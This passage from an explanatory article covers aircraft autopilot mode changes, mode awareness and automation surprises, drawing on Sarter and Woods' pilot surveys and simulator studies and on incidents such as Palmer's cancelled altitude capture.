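# Automation surprises and uncommanded mode changes: how control passes to a machine without the operator's knowledge

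## What does cockpit automation control, and what is a mode?

Cockpit automation is the equipment that flies an airliner along a chosen path while the pilots supervise it. A mode is a setting that determines which quantities the automation controls, such as airspeed or altitude, how it controls them, and what their targets are. Pilots select most modes by pressing buttons, but the automation can also switch modes without anyone selecting the new one, and pilots sometimes miss the change. They may then believe that the autopilot is holding their airspeed when it is holding a rate of climb and letting the airspeed drift.

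Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have written about this problem since the 1980s. Most of their evidence comes from the glass cockpit, a flight deck in which computer screens replace most of the separate dials. Sarter and Woods (1993) worked with pilots of the Boeing 737-300, an airliner of the mid-1980s. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, they describe how the new flight deck had turned these pilots into system managers, who controlled the aircraft indirectly by instructing the automation and stepped in when the plan changed or something unexpected happened.

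Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, uses everyday examples to explain the pilot's new role. A driver working the clutch in city traffic is in the control loop, while someone asleep as a coffee maker runs on its timer is out of it. A pilot watching an automated aircraft is on the loop, with nothing to do while the automation works but perhaps a great deal to do quickly if it fails. Barshi, a NASA researcher with airline pilot ratings, calls this the tricky position. Someone who had to supervise the coffee maker overnight would need an indication of its current state and enough knowledge of the order of its states to be awake for each transition.

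### The equipment in a Boeing 737-300

The flight management system (FMS) is the central computer in cockpit automation. It stores the planned route and can steer the aircraft along it. It also helps with navigation, fuel and performance calculations, and tracking the flight's progress. Each pilot has a control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen, for entering the route and the planned speeds and altitudes. The data are spread over many pages, and the screen shows only a little of them at a time. A separate map display shows the route.

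Pilots make quicker changes with the mode control panel, a row of buttons and knobs. The buttons select modes, and the knobs set targets for airspeed, heading, altitude and vertical speed, which is the rate of climb or descent in feet per minute.

Two devices carry out the instructions. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, including the elevator on the tail, which changes the aircraft's pitch by raising or lowering the nose. According to the *737 Automatic Flight Systems Summary*, two flight control computers do this, each commanding its own hydraulic actuators for pitch and roll. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers. A flight director computes the pitch and bank needed to meet the targets and displays them as guidance bars. Pilots can follow the bars by hand or let the autopilot do it. *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),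 lists confusion about which of the two is happening as a common error.

The flight mode annunciator shows the crew what the automation is currently set to do. In the 737-300, it is part of the attitude director indicator, the instrument that shows pitch and bank, and it uses abbreviations such as V/S for vertical speed and HDG SEL for a selected heading. Separate abbreviations show the pitch, roll and autothrottle modes. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, define a mode as a system's manner of behaviour and describe the status of a complex system as a vector of all its active modes. A pilot therefore has to read several entries together to know what the aircraft will do.

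Cockpit automation has several levels between flying by hand and full automation. The highest level includes two navigation modes, LNAV for the lateral path and VNAV for the vertical one, in which the flight management computer works through a sequence of stored targets with no further input. These modes suit cruise, when plans seldom change. Near an airport, controllers issue new headings and altitudes at short notice, so pilots tend to switch to the simpler modes on the mode control panel. Sarter and Woods counted at least five methods of changing altitude, at different levels of automation.

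The levels also interact. As a safety measure, a VNAV descent cannot go below the altitude set on the mode control panel. If the pilots enter a valid descent into the FMS but forget to set a lower altitude on the panel, the aircraft flies past the planned descent point at cruise altitude and slows down.

### Two ways to climb

An aeroplane climbs on whatever thrust its engines produce beyond what drag uses up. For a steady climb the relation is

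rate of climb = V × (T − D) ÷ W,

where V is the airspeed, T the thrust, D the drag and W the weight. Once the engines are at their limit, choosing an airspeed settles the rate of climb. Demanding a higher rate than that means giving up speed. Pitch can hold one of these quantities or the other, and the mode determines which.

| | Level change mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch holds | the selected airspeed | the selected rate of climb |
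| Thrust | stays at the climb limit | varies, to hold the airspeed |
| If the engines have too little to give | the climb slows | the airspeed falls |

To climb in level change mode, a pilot dials a new altitude, presses the LVL CHG button and sets the airspeed. According to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, written for a much later member of the same family, the autothrottle then holds limit thrust while the autopilot or flight director holds the airspeed, lowering the nose if the speed starts to drop. Because thrust is held at the limit, a heavy aircraft climbs more slowly.

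In vertical speed mode, the pilot selects a rate of climb or descent. The automation adjusts pitch to hold that rate, and the autothrottle can usually set enough thrust to maintain the airspeed. When it cannot, the flight director keeps commanding the selected rate and makes no correction to recover the airspeed, according to *Automatic Flight*, a guide for air traffic controllers.

Some invented figures of a realistic size show how fast this goes wrong. Suppose an airliner is climbing at a true airspeed of 280 knots, and that at full climb thrust the surplus T − D comes to 8 per cent of its weight. 280 knots is about 28,400 feet per minute, so the best steady climb at that speed is 8 per cent of this, or roughly 2,270 feet per minute. In level change mode the aircraft settles near that figure. Now put it in vertical speed mode with 3,000 in the window. The autopilot pitches up until the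 aircraft is climbing at 3,000, and the shortfall comes out of the airspeed at about half a knot per second, or close to 30 knots in the first minute. The FAA chapter, which is about light aircraft, warns that an autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall if the pilot commands a climb the engine cannot support. (The 737-300 has a protection against this, which works by changing the mode without any input from the crew.)

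So during the same manoeuvre, a climb to a new altitude, either the elevator or the engines can control airspeed. Designers deliberately pair pitch and thrust modes. On Airbus aircraft, each autopilot pitch mode goes with a particular thrust mode (Airbus, 2022). A Boeing patent application, *Method and apparatus for aircraft pitch and thrust axes control* (Robbins and Simpson, 1981), describes a system that transfers speed control from pitch to thrust and back as the flight requires. Such transfers are normal, and on most flights they do what the crew wanted.

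### Active and armed modes

An active mode is controlling the aircraft now. An armed mode is waiting for some condition, and becomes active when the condition comes true.

For example, a pilot flying level at 5,000 feet might dial 9,000 into the altitude window and select a climb of 1,000 feet per minute. Vertical speed is now the active pitch mode. In many autopilots, the same inputs also arm altitude hold. About four minutes later, as the aircraft nears 9,000 feet, altitude hold replaces vertical speed as the active mode and the aircraft levels off. The pilot pressed nothing at that moment, though the change carries out an earlier request.

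An armed or expected mode may also fail to engage. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Barshi attributes the loss partly to the pilots not recognising that the aircraft had stayed in heading mode and never switched to navigation mode. The crew needed to notice that an entry on the display had not changed, which is arguably harder than noticing a change.

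### Mode error, mode awareness and automation surprise

Mode problems were first studied in much simpler systems, such as text editors. In some editors, pressing a letter key types the letter in one mode and issues a command in another. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the system is in another. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) counted a mode error whenever a user tried to insert text in command mode or issue navigation commands in insert mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, attributes mode errors to a joint breakdown, in which the user loses track of the mode and the machine interprets the same input differently in different modes.

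Cockpits present many opportunities for errors of this type. Sarter and Woods mention an airliner in which pilots enter vertical speed and flight path angle through the same display. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same on it as a descent angle of 2.5 degrees, and the pilot has to check a mode indication to tell them apart.

A text editor does nothing until its user presses a key, so the danger is a wrong keystroke. Early cockpit automation was similar, with few modes, which changed only when the pilot changed them. Sarter and Woods argue that the older idea of mode error is inadequate for systems, such as autopilots, that can change mode by themselves, because the person supervising them can also make an error by failing to intervene.

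A car's cruise control falls somewhere between the two. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident that happened to Degani. Driving in slow traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot about the setting. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting to coast down the ramp. As the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control came back on, and he lost control of the car as it ran into the junction, which happened to be empty. The switches were in the same positions whether the system was only switched on or was engaged and temporarily overridden. Even a driver who fully understood the mechanism could not have told the two apart by looking, and would have had to remember whether he had set a speed.

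At that moment Degani lacked mode awareness, the supervisor's ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Anticipating matters as much as tracking because pilots do not watch the annunciator for a whole flight. Sarter and Woods point out that pilots have to predict when a change is due in order to look at the right indication at the right time. Degani and colleagues trace mode problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding how the system behaves in it, and predicting the consequences of the next transition.

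These resemble the questions that Earl Wiener, who surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in the late 1980s, described as the most common in glass cockpits: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods added a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?" The annunciator shows only the current modes, so a pilot who missed a change has to work out afterwards what triggered it.

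An automation surprise is an event in which automation does something its supervisor did not expect or cannot explain. Andre and Degani complained that the phrase was in common use and ill-defined, and writers sometimes confuse it with mode error and mode awareness, though the three differ. Mode error is something a person does, and mode awareness is something a person has or lacks. A pilot who has made no wrong input can still be surprised, and a crew that has lost mode awareness may not be surprised until the aircraft does something they can see or feel.

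Airbus cites Flight Safety Foundation figures from 1998–1999 showing that errors in using the automatic flight system and lack of awareness of its modes were causal factors in more than 20 per cent of approach-and-landing accidents. That figure is old and covers more than mode awareness. But RASG-PA, the regional aviation safety group for the Americas, was still alerting governments and airlines to the problem in *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2022).

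### Authority and responsibility

Authority is the power to decide and direct what a system does. Control authority is narrower and refers to which agent, human or machine, is controlling a quantity such as pitch or thrust at a given moment. Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome, whether legally, morally or within an organisation.

When a pilot engages the autopilot, control authority over pitch goes to the machine, but responsibility stays with the pilot in command, usually the captain. The international rules of the air make the pilot in command responsible for the operation of the aircraft whether or not handling the controls, and United States regulations also make the pilot in command the final authority on its operation. Neither rule makes an exception for a mode change the crew did not notice. Researchers disagree about whether such a change also takes away some of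 the pilot's wider authority.

*Automation*, a chapter of a 2003 FAA design standard, likewise requires that automated systems not remove the user from the command role. The FAA reasons that the user is ultimately responsible for the task and that automation can fail.

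## How can automation change mode when nobody told it to?

A text editor's next mode depends on its current mode and the key its user presses. An autopilot's next mode depends on more than that, and a transition rule sets out what:

next mode = f(current mode, pilot input, aircraft state, system state).

Aircraft state means quantities such as altitude and airspeed. System state covers the health of sensors and computers, stored settings, and armed modes. The function f is the logic the manufacturer programmed. Degani and Heymann give a typical example in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*: if the pilot pushes a certain button while the aircraft is in cruise mode and a descent profile is armed, the aircraft changes to descent mode. They estimate that such logical statements make up more than 80 per cent of the code in a modern automatic flight control system.

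Under this rule, f can return a new mode without any pilot input, for example when the altitude crosses a threshold. When a pilot does press a button, the result also depends on the other three terms, so the same button can have different effects a few seconds apart.

To predict the next mode, a pilot has to know f and the current value of each of its inputs, which is a lot to know. According to Hutchins in *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, the Boeing 747-400 has seven roll modes, nine pitch modes and five autothrottle modes. These could combine in 315 ways, of which about 60 occur.

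### What sets off a change

| Trigger | Term of the rule that changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft reaches a target | Aircraft state | Altitude capture replaces a climb mode near the selected altitude |
| A protection steps in | Aircraft state | Low airspeed ends a climb in vertical speed mode |
| An input has a side effect | Pilot input | A new setting during an altitude capture cancels the capture |
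| A sensor or subsystem fails | System state | Loss of a landing signal ends the approach mode |
| Another operator acts | Pilot input, from someone else | One pilot selects a new mode while the other is typing |

Some researchers use "uncommanded" only for mode changes made by protections, and classify the engagement of an armed mode separately. Here the word covers any change that nobody selected.

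Automation routinely changes mode on its own when it reaches a target. An airliner has to start levelling off before it reaches its new altitude, so the autopilot changes to a capture mode during the climb. Sherry, Feary and colleagues, in *Autopilot Tutor*, describe an autopilot that levels off along a gentle curve of 0.03 g, or 3 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity. The height needed to level off is roughly w² ÷ (2 × 0.03g), where w is the vertical speed, which gives about 145 feet from a climb of 1,000 feet per minute, 575 feet from 2,000 and 2,300 feet from 4,000. The altitude at which the mode changes therefore varies from climb to climb, and Degani and Heymann point out that the pilot does not know it beforehand.

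The capture can also change what controls the airspeed. Hutchins gives a rule for the 747-400 that holds except in the last few feet of an automatic landing. When the pitch mode holds a speed, the autothrottle holds a thrust setting, and when the pitch mode holds a path, the autothrottle holds a speed. So when a level change climb ends, control of airspeed passes from the elevator to the engines.

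Crews sometimes forget a target. A departure route from San Diego required aircraft to pass an early point at or below 8,000 feet to stay clear of military jets. Hutchins watched five of these departures from the spare cockpit seat of Boeing 757s, and three of the crews were surprised when the aircraft levelled off. In one case the controller had lifted the restriction and cleared the crew to 14,000 feet. They set 14,000 on the mode control panel and engaged VNAV, but the 8,000-foot limit was still in the FMS, as a line of text on one of its many pages. Five flights is a small sample, though Hutchins reports that other researchers saw the same thing on the same route.

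When a fault deprives the active mode of information it needs, the autopilot can revert, or change automatically to a mode that still works. According to Garmin's *Automatic Reversion to Pitch Hold Mode*, an autopilot that loses a valid vertical deviation signal during VNAV flight switches to a mode that holds the pitch. VNAV then arms itself so it can resume the profile if the signal returns. Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion*, a January 2024 article, describes a similar case in which the ground signal for an approach disappears or its receiver fails, and the aircraft reverts to vertical speed mode. The crew may find the change hard to detect because the aircraft is already descending.

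When another operator's action changes the mode, that operator has usually selected the new mode without a colleague realizing it. On another departure that Hutchins observed, the captain switched to heading select while the first officer was reprogramming the FMS. Hutchins thinks the first officer still believed that LNAV was steering. The aircraft flew off the route until the captain noticed.

Sometimes a pilot changes the mode by accident. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) published a captain's account of a DC-9 cruising at about 34,000 feet while the first officer cleaned the cockpit with a wet wipe. The wipe knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb mode. Light turbulence masked the slow climb, and the crew noticed only when the altitude alert sounded after the aircraft had climbed 250 feet.

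### A protection changes the mode: vertical speed to level change

An aircraft in vertical speed mode loses airspeed if its climb rate is too high. On some aircraft, a protection ends the mode before the wing stalls. The figures below are illustrative.

Take a 60-tonne airliner flying at 150 metres per second, about 290 knots, with 40 kilonewtons of thrust beyond what drag uses up. The aircraft can spend that surplus on climbing or on gaining speed:

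(T − D) × V = W × (rate of climb) + m × V × (acceleration),

where m is the mass and the other symbols are thrust, drag, airspeed and weight. At a steady speed the acceleration is zero, and the rate of climb comes to 10.2 metres per second, or about 2,000 feet per minute.

Now the pilot selects 3,000 feet per minute, which is 15.2 metres per second. Rearranging the equation gives

acceleration = (T − D) ÷ m − g × (rate of climb) ÷ V = 0.67 − 1.00 = −0.33 metres per second squared.

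The aircraft is losing about 0.6 knots every second. At this rate, a 30-knot margin above its minimum speed would last roughly 47 seconds. With the surplus thrust unchanged, the margin would actually last about 40 seconds, because a slowing aircraft has to climb more steeply to hold the same vertical speed.

In the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, the minimum speed is about 1.3 times the stalling speed for the current flap setting. When the airspeed falls to that minimum or slightly below it, the autopilot reverts from vertical speed mode to level change mode and aims for a speed five knots above the minimum. Once the aircraft reaches that higher speed, the pilots can select speeds normally again.

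| | Before the reversion | After the reversion |
|---|---|---|
| Active pitch mode | Vertical speed | Level change |
| What the elevator holds | A climb of 3,000 feet per minute | An airspeed five knots above the minimum |
| What the engines do | Give full climb thrust, too little to hold the airspeed | Give full climb thrust, as the mode requires |
| What varies | Airspeed, which is falling | Rate of climb |

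The nose drops and the climb slows while the aircraft regains speed. On the same figures, the climb then settles at about 1,800 feet per minute, although the pilot selected 3,000 and has not touched anything since. The engines were already at the climb limit, so their sound gives no clue. The change shows in the pitch, the instruments and a few letters on the flight mode annunciator. Sarter and Woods investigated whether pilots know that this reversion exists.

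According to *Flight Crew Operations Manual Bulletin No. GOT-18* (2021), vertical speed mode has no minimum speed reversion when the flaps are at 15 or more, and altitude hold has none at all. In those cases the autopilot stays engaged until the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, has been active for one second. The autopilot then disconnects and the guidance bars disappear. So in vertical speed mode, the same loss of airspeed can either change the mode or disconnect the autopilot, depending on the flap setting.

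Mode behavior also differs between aircraft types. Hutchins, who based his work on the 747-400, 757 and 767, wrote that vertical speed mode on Boeing aircraft gave no stall protection in a climb. According to the 737 manual, that is not true of the 737, so a pilot who moved between types could easily expect the wrong behavior.

The 737 also protects against flying too fast. If the aircraft is about to exceed a limit speed for its flaps, landing gear or structure while neither pitch nor thrust is controlling speed, an armed autothrottle changes to speed mode and holds the speed just below the limit.

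### A side effect changes the mode: "Oops, it didn't arm"

Everett Palmer, a NASA researcher, described a case in which a pilot unknowingly cancelled an altitude capture. The case came from a study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby (2002) retells it step by step in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

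On this autopilot, altitude capture has two stages. It is first armed while the aircraft climbs in whatever mode the pilot has chosen. Near the selected altitude, a pitch mode called ALT CAP becomes active and starts to level the aircraft off. At that moment, the armed capture switches off.

The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when they were cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set the new altitude, which armed altitude capture, and set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the IAS button, which selects a mode that uses pitch to hold airspeed. The events that followed took just over three seconds.

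| Event | Active pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft stop at 5,000 feet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain sets 5,000 feet and starts the climb | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Captain presses IAS | IAS | Yes | Yes |
| Three seconds later, the aircraft nears its altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes |
| A tenth of a second later, the captain turns the vertical speed wheel | Vertical speed | No | No |

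While the capture is armed, changing between IAS and vertical speed affects only how the aircraft gets to 5,000 feet, but once ALT CAP is active, the same change removes the limit on the climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

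The captain was wrong about the cause. The capture had armed and begun, and he had cancelled it himself by turning the wheel. But the annunciator's window for armed modes was blank, as it would have been if the capture had never armed. If he had turned the wheel a fifth of a second earlier, the capture would still have been armed and, according to the logic in Rushby's account, would have stopped the climb at 5,000 feet.

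No one can read a display and react to it in a tenth of a second. *Palmer’s Kill the Capture Event*, a short outline of the incident, describes the pilot looking at the altimeter, the vertical speed indicator and the annunciator before reaching for the wheel. In this account, the mode changed as he reached, so he had checked it but acted on an outdated reading.

Hutchins says some pilots select vertical speed shortly before a capture and reduce the rate, to make the level-off smoother for passengers. This normally works, but he says Palmer's pilot did it less than a second too late. A setting of 4,000 feet per minute does not fit well with a gentler level-off, since it was twice the rate the captain had first chosen. It would still have been a reduction if he was climbing faster than that in IAS mode, which he may have been, but Rushby's account does not make this clear.

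The vertical speed wheel effectively has opposite meanings before and during the capture. Before it, as Sherry and colleagues explain, turning the wheel means "go to the selected altitude at this rate", but during the capture it means "fly away from the selected altitude". Nothing on the control panel marks the difference. On the autopilot they studied, the annunciator could show the same vertical speed entry whether the aircraft was going to capture its altitude or fly away from it.

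The sequence of events comes from Palmer's observations, but the logic is partly Rushby's reconstruction, and he writes that he does not know whether it accurately represents the real autopilots. He wanted an example for model checking, a computer search through every possible sequence of modes. *Murphi busts an altitude* (Palmer, 1999) applies a similar analysis to an automation surprise.

### The same trap in other autopilots

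A crew described a related incident to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots and others. They were climbing through 26,500 feet to 27,000, and the autopilot had begun to capture that altitude, when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer set 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. At 300 feet per minute, the climb from 27,000 feet would have taken five minutes.

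Degani and Heymann worked out why, using a simpler example. An aircraft is climbing to 9,000 feet, and the capture starts at 7,000. At 8,500, the pilot receives a new clearance to a lower altitude. If the pilot sets 8,000, the aircraft descends and captures it, but if the pilot sets 6,000, the aircraft abandons the capture and climbs without limit. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the one at which the capture began.

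The display does not show that starting altitude. A pilot could learn it only by watching the altimeter at the instant the mode changed. The condition was also missing from the manual and the training, but Degani and Heymann argue that adding it there would not have been enough, because a pilot who knew the rule would still not know the starting altitude.

Other aircraft respond differently to the same input. On the 737 MAX, choosing a new altitude during a capture engages vertical speed mode at the existing rate. On the Airbus A320, choosing a lower altitude during a capture could engage an idle-thrust descent mode, which contributed to the 1990 crash at Bangalore.

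Choosing a higher target altitude during altitude capture puts the A320 into vertical speed mode, normally at its current rate. The Airbus article describes a flight on which this went wrong. The crew were too high on approach and selected a descent of 2,600 feet per minute. They then gave up the landing and began to climb, with the target altitude still set to 3,000 feet. Altitude capture started at about 2,500 feet, and they immediately raised the target to 5,000.

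This triggered the reversion to vertical speed mode. But the autopilot kept any selected vertical speed in memory for 45 seconds, and the old descent setting was still stored. The aircraft rose to about 2,950 feet, then pitched down and descended at 2,600 feet per minute with high thrust. The crew took more than 30 seconds after the mode change to realise something was wrong, despite a triple click, flashing guidance bars and a white box around the new mode. They took over manually, and the aircraft started climbing again from 1,400 feet above the ground.

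The problem came from the combination of two functions that each had a sensible purpose. The reversion is meant to keep the aircraft on its current path when a newly selected altitude conflicts with the active mode. The memory lets pilots set up a descent before they need it, and Airbus had lengthened the memory from 10 seconds to 45 so that they could set it up earlier.

### Why these changes exist, and how delay hides them

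Most automatic mode changes do what the crew wants. Altitude capture saves the pilot from starting every level-off at the right moment. An autopilot that waited for approval would fly through its target altitude whenever the crew were busy. Speed protections guard against stalls and structural damage, and a reversion after a lost signal keeps the aircraft under control while the pilots sort out the problem. Although Hutchins collected incidents, he stresses that much of modern mode management goes right and that automation greatly reduces the workload in some tasks.

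The incidents also provide little evidence of how often things go wrong. Hutchins cites a survey that found 184 reports of automation surprises in NASA's database for 1990 to 1994. Crews file those reports voluntarily, and the figure comes without the total number of flights or mode changes in that period.

Delay makes an unwanted mode change hard to catch. Sarter and Woods observe that in early automated systems, operators saw the effects of their inputs quickly and could usually recover. More capable automation can carry out a long sequence of actions after one instruction, so a wrong setting may have no visible effect until the person who made it has moved on to other work.

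A delay also makes the cause harder to find. A pilot who turns a knob and feels the aircraft respond at once can connect the two. In the A320, the crew selected a descent rate, then abandoned a landing, moved the thrust levers and set a new altitude before the descent rate came back. The cruise control that Andre and Degani describe came back on about ten minutes after the driver had overridden it. At San Diego, the crew loaded a route containing the altitude limit before take-off, and the aircraft acted on the limit only when it reached 8,000 feet.

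## What did Sarter and Woods find?

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots worked with cockpit automation through most of the 1990s, beginning at Ohio State University. They collected pilots' own accounts of surprises, watched crews learning a new aircraft, and designed a simulated flight that included the situations that had caused trouble. Later they studied the Airbus A320, whose automation could do more without pilot input.

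### How many pilots did the automation surprise?

Sarter and Woods started from a survey by Wiener (1989). *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* reported his three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. He asked volunteers how far they agreed with a list of statements, including "In the B-757 automation, there are still things that happen that surprise me." About 55 per cent of pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed with that statement, and about 20 per cent agreed that its FMS still had modes and features they did not understand.

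The pilots were generally enthusiastic about flying the aircraft, but they had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, summed up the mood as high enthusiasm with reservations about safety.

Pilots could agree with Wiener's statement whether the automation had surprised them once in a year or every week, and their agreement didn't show what had happened or whether it mattered. In a study published in 1992, Sarter and Woods sought those details by asking Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe particular surprises, as well as to respond to Wiener's two statements. They sent out 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies, from pilots with an average of 944 hours on the type.

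| Pilots | Agreed that the automation still surprised them | Agreed that they did not understand some modes or features |
|---|---|---|
| All 135 respondents | 67% | 45% |
| Under 1,200 hours of line experience | 79% | 51% |
| No earlier glass cockpit (104 pilots) | 72% | 54% |
| An earlier glass cockpit (19 pilots) | 42% | 11% |

Fewer than half of the pilots with 1,200 hours or more said that the automation still surprised them, and no more than a third said there were modes or features they did not understand. Experience appears to help, although the survey compared different pilots rather than following the same ones over time. The group with an earlier glass cockpit was also very small: 42 per cent of 19 is eight people.

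The bigger weakness is the response rate of 15 per cent. About 90 of the 887 pilots are known to have agreed with the first statement. The true figure for the airline could therefore be anywhere from 10 per cent, if none of the pilots who didn't reply would have agreed, to 95 per cent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but pilots with a striking experience to report may well have been more likely to reply.

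A later survey at another airline makes it less likely that Wiener's results were a fluke. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999) put 15 of his statements to pilots of the 757 and the closely related 767. The pilots' attitudes were slightly more positive but closely matched those Wiener found, even though they had far more experience of the aircraft, with a median of about 2,570 hours compared with 1,100 in the second phase of his study. Only 575 of 2,909 questionnaires came back, however, so if such surveys attract a particular sort of pilot, this one probably did too.

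Hutchins and colleagues also added a statement of their own, "I always consult the flight mode annunciator". They suspected that some pilots would answer with what they were supposed to do, a problem that affects any survey of cockpit habits. Several admitted that they did not always consult the annunciator, and wrote in the margin that they knew they should.

### What were the surprises?

The descriptions that Sarter and Woods collected are more useful than the ratings. The largest group concerned VNAV, the mode that flies a stored vertical profile. Its logic and calculations alone accounted for 38 reports, many from pilots who could not picture the path the computer had calculated and so could not tell what the aircraft would do to follow it.

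In one case, a controller told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but left the old cruise altitude in the FMS. When they reached the point where the descent should have started, the autopilot, autothrottle and VNAV were engaged, but the aircraft stayed level. By the time the pilots worked out why, the airspeed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. They started the descent, and the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path, which set off an air traffic control alert and brought the aircraft to its maximum speed.

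Another 54 reports concerned data entry. The airline ran three slightly different versions of the FMS software, and an entry that worked in one could fail in another with the message "Invalid Entry". Some of these failures contributed to altitude violations.

Uncommanded mode changes accounted for 28 reports, or about one in seven. Pilots most often mentioned the automatic switch from vertical speed mode to level change mode to protect airspeed. They found uncommanded changes hard to follow on their displays.

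The figure of 28 does not measure how common these events are. The questionnaire covered only surprises, which excluded uneventful mode changes, and pilots could not report changes they never noticed. The figure does show that pilots already flying the aircraft recognised uncommanded changes as a nuisance, and that they complained more about VNAV and data entry.

For the second half of the 1992 study, Sarter observed pilots training to move to the 737-300. She watched ten crews in a simulator without motion, over fifteen sessions of about three hours each. Instructors occasionally stopped the flight to ask questions, so she could hear how pilots explained the system as well as see how they used it.

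With few exceptions, pilots had trouble entering data or finding a page only in the first three of the six scenarios. In the later ones, their errors and questions were about how the parts of the FMS worked together, and keeping track of uncommanded mode changes was among the most frequent problems. For example, after an automatic level-off, a pilot who wanted to climb again had to select a climb mode first.

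Some pilots had knowledge that they could recite but not use, which psychologists call inert knowledge. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff and climb, but be unable to apply that to an aborted takeoff.

Sarter and Woods considered it important that the training sessions and the survey revealed the same kinds of difficulty. This agreement is reasonably good evidence for their findings, because the trainees were new to the aircraft and the survey respondents flew it professionally. But a single observer collected the training data, and Sarter and Woods list the most common problems without reporting how often each occurred. The agreement would have been more convincing with a second observer who didn't know about the survey.

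### A flight with the problems built in

In their experiment, published in 1994, Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their transition training and had no glass cockpit hours.

Each flew alone from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a part-task trainer, a simulator for teaching one part of the job, in this case the FMS. It had all the relevant instruments but no motion, and nobody could fly it by hand below 1,000 feet. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. The flight took about 60 minutes because the experimenters sped up the quiet stretches.

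The scenario included probes, which were tasks, failures and questions designed to reveal what a pilot knew about the automation or had noticed about its state. For example, a controller might change the clearance, or a radio signal might fail. When there was no time to simulate an event, the experimenters asked the pilot during a calm part of the flight what they would do. An observer recorded the results on a sheet prepared in advance. The experimenters did not record video because pilots and their unions were unlikely to agree to it, so nobody could later check how the observer had scored an ambiguous answer.

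Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks of changing the route, setting up a holding pattern or installing an approach. The results for the questions about modes were very different.

| What the experimenters asked | Correct answers, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How to abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 |
| The two main autothrottle indications during the takeoff roll | 5 |
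| The height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways of leaving approach mode after it has captured the landing signals | 3 |
| What happens if the selected climb rate in vertical speed mode is too high | 9 |
| How the FMS holds its target speed in a VNAV path descent | 9 |

### Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots

On the runway, the pilot advances the thrust levers partway and presses a takeoff button. The annunciator then shows N1, a measure of engine speed, and the autothrottle drives the levers forward to takeoff thrust. At 64 knots, the annunciator changes from N1 to THR HOLD, for "throttle hold". The autothrottle now leaves the levers where they are, and the pilot can move them by hand.

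If something goes wrong at 40 knots and the pilot pulls the levers back, the autothrottle pushes them forward again because it is still in N1 mode with takeoff thrust as its target. The pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle first. At 70 knots, pulling the levers back would have been enough.

Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling back the levers, applying reverse thrust and braking manually, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the experimenters then asked directly whether they would disconnect it, three realised they had missed that step. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. Only four pilots said at once that they would disconnect the autothrottle, and one of those thought this was merely standard procedure and did not know what the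 autothrottle would do if left connected.

This closely resembles the classic mode error. The change from N1 to THR HOLD is also uncommanded, since the airspeed triggers it. To know whether the levers will stay put, a pilot has to know the rule and whether the aircraft is above or below 64 knots.

The sixteen pilots made their mistake while describing how they would abort a takeoff, and none of them actually aborted one. Sarter and Woods later wrote that the pilots "did not disengage the autothrottles", which could suggest that a takeoff was under way. In a real takeoff, a pilot would have a hand on the levers and might well feel them moving forward, as the two pilots who proposed holding them back argued at the debriefing. Sarter and Woods doubted this argument because they thought a pilot who did not expect the levers to move was unlikely to be ready to stop them. Either view could be right,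 and a simulator that allowed the manoeuvre could have settled the question.

The sample was also small. If the 20 pilots had been chosen at random, a result of 16 out of 20 would be compatible with a true figure of about 56 to 94 per cent of pilots. They were volunteers from an airline that was cooperating with the research, so the uncertainty is greater than that range suggests. It still seems safe to say that many pilots did not know the rule.

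### Getting out of approach mode

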